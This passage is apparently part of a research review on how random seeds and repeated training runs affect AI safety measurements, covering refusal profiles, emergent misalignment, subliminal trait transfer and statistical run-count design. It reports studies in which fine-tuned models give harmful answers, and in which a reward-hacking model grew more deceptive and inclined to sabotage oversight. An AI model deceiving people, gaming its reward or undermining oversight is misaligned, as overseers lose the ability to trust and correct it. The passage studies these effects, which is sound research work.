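The profiles of assistants built on these three base models correlated at only 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different pretraining seeds than to the 0.985 for assistants with a single base model on this data recipe, so the seed does not determine the profile. The change of hardware can't explain the low correlation, because assistants built on the two reruns, which used the same hardware and software as each other, still correlated at only 0.851.

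In a separate test of how GPU rounding errors build up, runs with the same seed had slightly different weights after the first training step. After 100 steps, the distance between their weights was about 2% of the size of the weights. After full training, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original model as a model with a different seed would be.

The pretraining run therefore explains what two assistants have in common better than its seed does, because reusing a base model reproduces a refusal profile and reusing a seed doesn't. Every assistant built on a run inherits its final weights, which depend on both the seed and rounding errors that the seed doesn't control. Rounding had no such effect in the later stages, where repeating the training with the same seed gave a corrected correlation of 0.9999.

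It is unclear whether sharing a seed makes the assistants agree more. The correlation of 0.844 is 0.030 above the average for different seeds, but that average covers three pairs of base models with values from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless prompts, assistants from base models with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than those from base models with different seeds (0.851). The team repeated only one seed, so any small advantage could be specific to that base model.

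The seed controls both the initial weights and the data order, and two more pretraining runs separated their effects. One run used the first base model's initial weights and the second's data order, and the other did the reverse. Assistants correlated at 0.822 when their base models shared only the initial weights or only the data order, and at 0.823 when their base models shared neither.

These differences are close to zero, and their confidence intervals extend less than 0.01 in either direction. But the intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and each average comes from two pairs of base models. When the team recalculated the differences leaving out one base model at a time, the standard errors were between 0.04 and 0.06. The experiment rules out initial weights or data order as the explanation for most of the gap between 0.82 and 0.985, but either could have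 a small effect.

### Checks and limits

To check whether the main result depended on model size, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models on one data recipe. Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at 1 billion. The effect therefore appeared at all three sizes, but these results don't establish whether it persists in models hundreds of times larger.

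The choice of safety data made little difference to the effect of sharing a base model. The team replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections and retrained assistants from three base models. Sharing a base model then raised the correlation by 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and seeds with the original examples.

A more serious concern is that mistakes by the judge, WildGuard, could make assistants with the same base model look more alike than they are. These assistants often write nearly identical responses, and WildGuard may make the same mistake on both. Two authors therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four assistants by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels. With three responses per prompt and no correction for noise, their labels gave a correlation of 0.635 for assistants with the same base model and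 0.479 for those with different base models, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

The judge's labels gave a larger difference than the human labels on the same responses (0.203 versus 0.156), so the judge may exaggerate the effect, although the gap could be due to chance. The human labels are also imperfect. The two authors disagreed on 332 responses, and in 214 of these the final label matched that of the author who had registered the paper's prediction. But each author's own labels still gave a positive difference (0.144 and 0.124).

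WildGuard's main fault is that it misses refusals. In an audit of the 150 assistants, it labelled 55% of responses to adversarial prompts as non-refusals, while human labellers counted only 30%. It rarely mistook a non-refusal for a refusal. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the non-refusal rates by the share of non-refusal labels that people confirmed, with a separate factor for each of the two sources of prompts. The correction changed the effect of sharing a base model only from 0.173 to 0.168. It can't remove errors that affect some prompts more than others, which are the ones most likely to distort a profile. The hand-labelled responses and a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, are better evidence about those errors. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the correlations on one data recipe were 0.988 for a shared base model and 0.841 for different pretraining runs.

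All the base models come from the DataDecide family, and all the assistants had the same kind of supervised and preference training, with no reinforcement learning. Extending the experiment to the size of current models would take much more compute. Pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with 30 for turning a base model into an assistant. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different seeds, which took about 15,000 GPU-hours per model on an older type of GPU.

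### Earlier results with BERT

Before anyone repeated pretraining to study refusals, researchers had done it with BERT, an early Google language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as classifying sentences. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained ten copies of BERT at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the largest size, accuracy on this task had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across runs. Yet two models gave different answers to 8.6% of the questions when they shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 10.1% when their pretraining seeds differed.

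Most of the disagreement therefore appeared even without a new pretraining run. Zhong and colleagues found that the fine-tuning seed accounted for two to eight times as much variance in individual predictions as the pretraining seed, and that the ratio was higher for larger models. In the refusal profiles of Chang and colleagues, however, the pretraining run accounted for about eleven times as much variance as the fine-tuning seed, according to the calculation above.

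This difference may arise because the studies used different kinds of test. The BERT models answered questions similar to those in their fine-tuning data, so every copy had learned how to answer most of them. Chang and colleagues used disguised harmful requests and removed prompts that closely matched their training data. If fine-tuning teaches a model little about how to respond to such prompts, its response may depend more on what it learned in pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning seeds controlled different things. Fine-tuning BERT for classification normally adds an output layer with random initial weights, whereas the fine-tuning seed that Chang and colleagues used changed only the order of the examples. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

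The pretraining seed affects bias more than the task results would suggest. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. They used the copies to study gender bias in how models work out whom a pronoun refers to, and whether a change to the training data reduces it. They warn that a result from one copy may be specific to that copy rather than a consequence of the training procedure. Chang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that measures of bias shift with the pretraining seed.

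They address this with a statistical method called the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of the pretraining runs and the test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty from both the runs and the examples. An interval calculated by resampling only prompts, like those for the same-seed reruns, describes how the result might change with other prompts but not with other pretraining runs.

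### Branches of one pretraining run

Two models that refuse equally often can still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining in six separate branches. Each branch added 500 million tokens, or about 1%, and the branches differed only in the content of those tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another used safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

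All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the web and safety branches scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general capability and following instructions. The team then trained both on the same 60,000 preference comparisons about general helpfulness. Averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds for the later training, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also reduced refusal more in the web branch (16.9 points) than in the safety branch (6.1 points), although both learned the task equally well.

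The position of the safety text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more models on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. After preference training, refusal fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

This doesn't conflict with the small effect of data that Chang and colleagues found on refusal profiles. Lu and colleagues measured how often models refuse, and Chang and colleagues also found that data affect that rate. Lu and colleagues also chose special text for the last stage of pretraining, while the DataDecide recipes are all general corpora. Finally, they compared average rates, which can be similar even when models refuse different prompts. The two branches may already have differed in this way before preference training began, and comparing their refusal profiles at that point might have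 shown it.

The three seeds in this study apply only to the training after the branches split. Each branch went through its last portion of pretraining only once, so the main experiment can't measure how much two branches with the same content would differ by chance. Other results make chance an unlikely explanation for the differences between branches. The branch that ended with filtered web text gained no protection, and safety text reduced the loss of refusal from 25.3 points to 10.5 in a second model family.

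The effect may be small for models trained at full length. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds. After 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests than the web branch, so it retained a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harm.

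## Emergent misalignment and other behaviours across repeated runs

Emergent misalignment shows up in a model's answers to harmless questions, whereas refusal tests measure its responses to harmful requests. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Unlike models trained on secure code, the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence when a user wanted to make money quickly.

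One misaligned model is enough to show that such training can cause misalignment, but researchers have to repeat the training to find out how reliably it does.

### Repeated runs with GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the fine-tuning of GPT-4o three times for each data set and plotted the result for each seed. Besides using code, they wrote questions in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain they made one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment and the correct answers did not, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the seed.

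Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones, across 24 runs of each kind (eight domains with three seeds each). This gap may come partly from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers also wrote more absurd or satirical responses, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein also reproduced the original result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On eight questions from the original study, their GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. Betley and colleagues had reported about 20% on these questions, which they had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The difference between 7.5% and 20% could come from the judge, OpenAI's fine-tuning service or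 the training run, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

### Twelve open models and two seeds

The same study has the widest test of whether the effect repeats in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code. They used LoRA for one pass through 5,400 examples, or about 43 steps. They say they evaluated each model with two random seeds, so it is not entirely clear whether the seed changed the training. But they chose stopping points separately for each seed, which suggests that it did.

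The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's. Subtracting removes any harm from fine-tuning on code in general, which matters because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Because the measure is a difference, a seed can change it by changing either model's score.

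The table gives the results for eight of the 12 models. A positive number means that the insecure-code model was more misaligned.

| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
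| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | no result |

Schreiber and Goldstein call an effect consistent if it is significant with both seeds and inconsistent if it is significant with only one. Two models show a consistent effect, three show an inconsistent one, and six show no effect with either seed. Llama-3.1-8B has a result for only one seed. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is far from universal, since only 17% of the open models show it consistently.

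### Testing the word "inconsistent"

If a result is significant with one seed but not with the other, that doesn't show that the seeds differ. Finding out whether they do requires comparing the two results directly.

The published p-values make this possible. If $\Delta$ is the measured effect and $z$ is the number of standard errors that corresponds to its p-value, the standard error is $|\Delta|/z$. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a p-value of 0.205 corresponds to 1.27 standard errors and one of 0.010 to 2.58, so the standard errors are

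$$\frac{1.34}{1.27}\approx1.06,\qquad\frac{2.29}{2.58}\approx0.89$$

The two effects differ by 0.95, and the standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{1.06^2+0.89^2}\approx1.38$$

Two runs with the same true effect would differ by at least this much about half the time. The data are too noisy to tell whether the true effects differed, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from about −1.8 to 3.7.

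The same calculation is rougher for the other two "inconsistent" models, because their second p-values are given only as below 0.001. If both seeds had the same standard error, the p-value for the difference between them would be about 0.14 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base. Neither is strong evidence that the seed mattered.

Requiring a significant result in both of two runs means that many stable effects will be classed as inconsistent. Suppose the true effect is the same in both runs and equal to two standard errors. Each run then has about a 52% chance of reaching significance, so both will reach it 27% of the time, exactly one 50% of the time, and neither 23% of the time.

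Averaging the two seeds uses the data better. The average effect for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is 1.8, with a p-value of about 0.009, and the p-values for the other two models' averages are below 0.001. By this measure, five of the 12 models show emergent misalignment, rather than two. These p-values account only for noise in the sampled responses, so they apply only to these two runs.

The best evidence of a real difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the rule classifies as "no effect". Its effect changed sign between seeds, from +0.33 to −0.37. The implied standard errors are about 0.17 and 0.18, so the difference of 0.70 has a p-value of about 0.005. This was the lowest p-value among 11 pairs, and the chance of at least one this low would be about 5% if no pair truly differed. The seed probably mattered here, but its effect was small on a ten-point scale.

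The results for some models are much less precise than the design suggests. Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation above 5, so with 720 responses from each model, the standard error of the difference could be at most 0.26. The standard error of 1.06 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is possible only if at least one of the two models had about 45 usable responses or fewer. A likely reason is that the team excluded responses that the judge had marked as code, which a model recently trained on code may write often.

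The evidence for no effect is therefore weak for some models. GPT-OSS-20B has a similar standard error, and its 95% interval with seed 200 runs from about −2.6 to +1.6. That range includes an effect as large as the one classed as consistent in Qwen3-235B.

Schreiber and Goldstein also corrected for having run 23 tests, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They report that six of the seven significant effects survive, but applying the method to the published p-values keeps all seven, with an adjusted p-value of 0.033 for the weakest. The same two models are consistent under both counts.

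In all five models with a significant effect, the effect was larger with seed 200. The same seed would give the larger effect in all five by chance only one time in 16. If each seed put the examples in the same order for every model, seed 200's order may have been slightly more harmful, and the models' results would be less independent than they appear.

### Training past convergence

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to overtraining. On their account, a model first learns to write insecure code, and its answers to other questions get worse only if training continues. They tested models at several points in training to find the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code one. In the seven runs that ended with a significant effect, models at this checkpoint had gained an average of 93% of the skill at writing insecure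 code.

If this is right, it could explain why an effect is clear with only one of the seeds. In the three models with a single significant result, the last safe checkpoint with seed 200 was at step 28, 32 or 36 out of 40. When misalignment appears this late, a run where it develops slightly more slowly will end before the test can detect it.

The safe stopping point varied between seeds for Qwen3-235B but not for DeepSeek-V3.1, where it was step 8 with both. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed, when the model had gained 97% of the skill, and step 12 with the other, when it had gained 75%. A developer who chose step 24 based only on the first of these runs would have got a significantly misaligned model with the other seed.

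A checkpoint counts as safe when its p-value is at least 0.05, so noisy results make later checkpoints look safe. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has one of the largest standard errors and the latest safe checkpoint, so its misalignment may have started well before step 36 and gone undetected. The evidence is better for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose effect with seed 100 stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply.

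Seeds made a more striking difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became significantly less truthful only after it had fully learned to write insecure code. With seed 200, it became less truthful by step 3, when it had gained only 6% of the skill. The seeds had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-70B, which became less truthful before it had learned anything about the task with seed 100, but only after 93% of the learning with seed 200. Schreiber and Goldstein treat early and late declines in truthfulness as two patterns of learning and ask what determines which one a model follows. The seed apparently determined the pattern in these two models.

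### Loss and learning-rate schedules

If a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, some training runs should reach that solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a run by trying several learning rate schedules. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and some of the schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate to push the model out of its current solution.

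They searched for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another and was also better aligned. Writing $\ell$ for a run's training loss and $S$ for its alignment score, their measure is the largest such advantage:

$$\max_{A,B\,:\;\ell_A<\ell_B}\;(S_A-S_B)$$

This difference was small and kept shrinking, roughly as a power law, as the team used more responses to measure alignment. One would expect this from noise alone, because the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, and the largest of many noisy differences shrinks with that error. If one run had truly been better aligned, a difference would have remained as the team added responses.

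In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. Schreiber and Goldstein found that skill at the task had almost no correlation with scores on their alignment test. These results are compatible because a model's loss can keep falling after its skill has reached its maximum. Once the model writes insecure code nearly every time, it can still lower its loss by making the exact training answers more probable. Both results fit the idea that misalignment grows during this later phase.

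In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule for one model and one data set, and did not study seeds. Their result makes it less likely that some seeds lead to a safe solution at the same loss, but doesn't rule it out. It also suggests that studies comparing seeds should report the final training loss of each run, because a run with less misalignment and a higher loss may simply have learned less.

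### The length of the training answers

Superficial features of the data can also change the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover quickly. Forty examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

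The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote the data so that both had similar lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier studies claimed. However, they did reproduce the original misalignment, so their experiment supports a narrower conclusion about recovery.

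This result is a reason for caution about other studies of recovery. Wang and colleagues report that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Their finding may well hold, since they used a different model and different data, but the length of their model's answers is also worth checking.

Sensitivity to length can explain why two studies with different data disagree. It is a poor explanation for the differences between seeds in the 12 open models, because both runs of each model used the same code examples. Changing the seed can change the order in which a model sees those examples, but not how long their answers are.

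### Questions, judges and thresholds

Some apparent variation comes from the choice of test questions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct once each on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. On 168 questions outside the training topics, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the three models' answers were misaligned, respectively. On a separate set of nine questions, the rates were 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. Changing the questions moved each rate by 12 to 16 percentage points, more than the gap between any two models on the larger set.

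The confidence intervals in that study come from resampling the nine questions, so they don't include variation between training runs. Its main finding is that three of the five most important attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) were the same in all three models. But without a second run on the same advice, we can't tell whether two models trained on different advice share fewer heads than two models trained on the same advice.

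Most studies count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100, and a threshold can exaggerate small differences. Suppose the scores from two runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 and averages of 62 and 56. Then 5.5% of answers in the first run and 9.7% in the second score below 30, so a six-point difference in the average nearly doubles the reported rate. In the study of 12 open models, however, classifying runs by average score and by the share of low scores identified the same affected runs, so the threshold doesn't explain the mixed results there.

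Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to make such results more comparable. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. It excludes items on the same subject as the training data and uses two judges from different model families. The team tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 data sets, and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

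They trained each combination only once, so some of these differences could come from the seed. A second run on the same data would show how much the eight behaviours change by chance.

For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. They gave the control the same seed and conclude that randomness in training can't explain a difference between the two models. That would be true only if the seed had the same effect on both. If it shifts each result with a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the two shifts have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between the models has a variance of

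$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this variance is $\sigma^2$, the same as for a single result. One seed is not enough to estimate the correlation. The controls are still useful because they showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts themselves are unlikely to have caused the effect.

### Traits passed on through distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a teacher model. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. For example, a student trained on number sequences written by a teacher that prefers owls also comes to prefer owls. In their experiments, this did not occur when the teacher and student started from different weights. Their theoretical explanation is that, under certain conditions, training on any of the teacher's output moves the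 student's weights toward the teacher's, provided that both started from the same weights.

Seeds matter here because the teacher and student may need to share one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. On its account, the teacher acts much like a random network that turns a preference into slight changes in the numbers, and only a student with the same structure can recover the preference from those changes.

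In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with repeated pretraining runs. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and measured how likely each student was to name that animal. They compared the students with controls trained on numbers generated without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than every control, and the difference in percentage points between each of those students and its matched control. The Pythia models here have 160 million parameters and the OLMo models have 1 billion.

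| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among these | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, initial weights but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
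| OLMo, corpus but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

In every row, more students exceeded the controls than chance would explain, so shared initial weights are not necessary for this. They appear to help in Pythia, where 47% of students exceeded the controls when only the initial weights matched, compared with 19% when neither the weights nor the data order matched. They made no such difference in OLMo. Sharing the whole base model had by far the largest effect in both families, much as it did for refusal profiles.

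The published counts imply roughly 50,000 students for the Pythia rows alone. All of these students and their teachers came from about ten base models, so they are not 50,000 independent tests of the pretraining seed. The row for shared data order depends on only three base models, two that the team pretrained with new initial weights and one that it retrained for comparison.

The team had to pretrain those models because of an error in PolyPythia, a public collection of repeated Pythia runs. Tang and colleagues discovered that some PolyPythia models, which were supposed to differ only in their initial weights, had not used different seeds for those weights. Any study that relied on these models to measure the effect of initial weights would therefore have found little or none.

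The gains in the table also don't measure the spread between student seeds. The team trained three seeds for each recipe, but the rows combine these with many different training settings and teachers. Strong transfer between unrelated models is possible, with a gain of 61 points in one case, but it is rare, as the median gain is 0.8. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that made the students worse at predicting text.

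Whether a trait passes on depends on both models. Tang and colleagues took checkpoints from the pretraining of one model and used each as both teacher and student. They could describe the transfer from checkpoint $i$ to checkpoint $j$ quite accurately as a product,

$$T_{ij}\approx s_i\,r_j$$

with a correction for how close the checkpoints were. Here $s_i$ measures how well a checkpoint transmits a preference and $r_j$ how readily one acquires it. Across 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints, this explained 95% to 98% of the variation, and 90% to 97% when the team tested it on data that it had not used for fitting. Transfer within a single checkpoint rose sharply late in pretraining, at different times in different runs. A failed experiment with one base model may therefore mean only that this model is a poor teacher or a poor student.

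The distillation method also matters. In a second set of experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of text the teacher had written. Every student exceeded its control, whether or not it shared initial weights, data order or corpus with the teacher, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

### Seeds for the teacher's data

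The teacher's decoding seed also affects a student, because it determines the numbers the teacher writes, which become the student's training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that this seed matters much more than the student's training seed. They therefore generated six data sets of 10,000 examples each for most experiments. A study that trains several students on one data set would miss most of the variation across seeds.

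Their graphs show the average over the six data sets with a band of 1.96 standard errors on each side, the usual 95% interval for large samples. With only six results, a proper 95% interval is about 31% wider. The band also shows the uncertainty in the average rather than the spread of individual runs, whose standard deviation is about two and a half times the standard error. Two developers who each generate one data set could therefore see quite different amounts of transfer even where the band is narrow.

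Other choices can have a larger effect than the seed. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested a Qwen model with its default system prompt, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the share rose to 97.9%. Testing with a different prompt from the one used in training usually removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues report these results as single figures, without the spread across data sets.

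They also found that the effect disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia-160M after updating all the weights with a simple optimizer and a high learning rate. The disagreement is about models and training settings, so running more seeds of either experiment would not resolve it.

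The 95% intervals in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) cover only the sampling of 500 responses and leave out variation between data sets and training seeds.

### Reward hacking, deception and sycophancy

Reinforcement learning adds more randomness. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies in the ordinary way on one set of reward heads, and a minority ended up worse than their starting model.

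Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on four kinds of task, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment increased during training and was stronger in a version of the model with no safety training. Later checkpoints were also less coherent, so the team reported results from the last checkpoint at which no more than 5% of responses were incoherent. This rule complicates comparisons between runs, because a run that loses coherence sooner is measured earlier in training, when it has had less time to become misaligned.

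The same team also studied a model that had learned to hack its reward on real coding tasks. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. This shows that reward hacking can have these side effects, but the team's summary does not give the number of runs or the spread of results, so it is unclear how often they would recur in other runs.

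Schreiber and Goldstein found that deception also increased after training on insecure code. GPT-4o's accuracy on a deception test fell from 51.4% to 26.9%, while a model trained on secure code scored 50.0%. This was the largest change on any of their tests and more than three times the change they found with the 48 questions from the original study. Response sampling is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but each model has only one score, so the results don't show how much the scores would change with a new seed.

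EMERGE tests deception and sycophancy with about 400 items each, so it can measure a finished model quite precisely. But it has one run per combination, so it gives no estimate of how much either behaviour varies between runs. Repeating one of its 13 data sets with a second seed would take eight more fine-tuning runs, plus eight for the controls. This would show, for instance, whether a model that became sycophantic in the first run would do so again or become deceptive instead.

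## How many training runs a safety claim needs

Whether a safety claim needs more than one training run depends on what the claim is about. A claim that a released model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests is about one fixed set of weights. Testing it requires enough prompts, several responses to each and a reliable judge, but no retraining, since a second run would produce a different model. The claim no longer applies once the developer replaces the model, even if the new one is trained with the same recipe.

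A claim about a method or a data set also covers models that nobody has trained yet. One therefore has to repeat the fine-tuning to show that fine-tuning a particular base model on Dolly makes it less safe, and repeat the pretraining on each corpus to show that one corpus gives safer models than another. Testing a single model on a million prompts can't replace these repeated runs, because it only measures that model more precisely. A single model can, however, prove that something can happen.

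### A model of the measured score

Suppose that a developer pretrains $B$ base models from one recipe (the same data, code and settings), fine-tunes each of them $F$ times, and runs a safety test $R$ times on every resulting model. We can write the score from test $r$ of fine-tune $f$ of base model $b$ as

$$y_{bfr}=\mu+\beta_b+\varphi_{bf}+\varepsilon_{bfr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe's mean, the average score of all the models it could produce. The pretraining run shifts the score by $\beta_b$ and the fine-tuning run by $\varphi_{bf}$. The last term is measurement noise from the prompts, the decoding and the judge. If these effects are independent, with variances $\sigma_B^2$, $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the average of all the scores has variance

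$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{BF}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{BFR}$$

Repeating the test reduces only the last term. Adding fine-tunes of each base model reduces the last two, and only adding base models reduces all three.

The formula treats the noise as new in every test, but developers normally reuse the same prompts. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents that navigate maps, divides the noise further into three sources: maps that are harder for every agent, maps that are harder only for agents from certain seeds, and differences between an agent's repeated attempts at the same map. If we divide prompt noise the same way, the part due to prompts that are hard for every model shrinks only with more prompts, not with more models. This part cancels when two recipes are compared on the same prompts. Repetition does not reduce the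 error from a judge that consistently mistakes refusals for compliance.

### The error of one model

Chang and colleagues estimated these variances from the failure rates of their 150 assistants. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between base models with the same data, 2.1 between fine-tuning seeds, and 0.15 from sampling the responses. The table shows the resulting standard error of a recipe's mean failure rate, in percentage points.

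| Base models | One fine-tune of each | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Two base models with one fine-tune each give a lower error than one base model with four fine-tunes, though the confidence intervals overlap. By the same formula, reducing the error to 1 point would take 12 base models with one fine-tune each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of fine-tunes would reduce it that far.

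For illustration, split the variance of a single model's score, $3.44^2$, between base model and fine-tuning in the ratio 32 to 19, which are their shares of the variance in average failure rates. Six fine-tunes of one base model then have an error of

$$\sqrt{3.44^2\left(\frac{32}{51}+\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{19}{51}\right)}\approx2.9$$

and no number of fine-tunes brings it below about 2.7. The two sets of figures use slightly different scales, because the shares come from rates corrected for the judge's errors and the 3.44 does not. On the judge's own scale the ratio is 31 to 18, which gives almost the same result.

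Six fine-tunes of one base model therefore provide much less evidence than six independent runs. The correlation between two such fine-tunes is 32/51, or about 0.63, so by the formula for the effective size of a reward-model ensemble, six of them count as about 1.4 independent models. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) avoids this problem in its analysis of the MultiBERTs collection by using only one fine-tuned model from each of the 25 pretraining runs.

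Sampling more responses per prompt would hardly reduce the error. If Chang and colleagues had drawn one response to each prompt instead of 20, a single model's error would have risen only from 3.44 to about 3.5. Repeated testing matters more on small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 decoding seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on mathematics tests of only 30 or 40 problems. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations.

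The number of runs needed also depends on the behaviour being measured. For refusals of harmless prompts, the standard deviation between base models was 4.1 points, and one model's error was 4.51. Estimating an average over-refusal rate may therefore take more pretraining runs than estimating an average failure rate.

### Comparing two recipes

When a study compares two recipes using one model from each, both models contribute an error, so the difference has a standard error of $3.44\sqrt2\approx4.9$ points. The recipes' true means had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues found that such a comparison ordered the two recipes differently from the averages of all six models per recipe in 23.4% of cases (95% interval 17.6% to 29.3%). The rate was 14.8% when the averages were at least 2 points apart and 0.6% when they were at least 8 points apart.

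The six-model averages also contain error, and they include the models being compared. The rate measured against the true means is probably slightly higher, at about 25% if all the effects are normally distributed.

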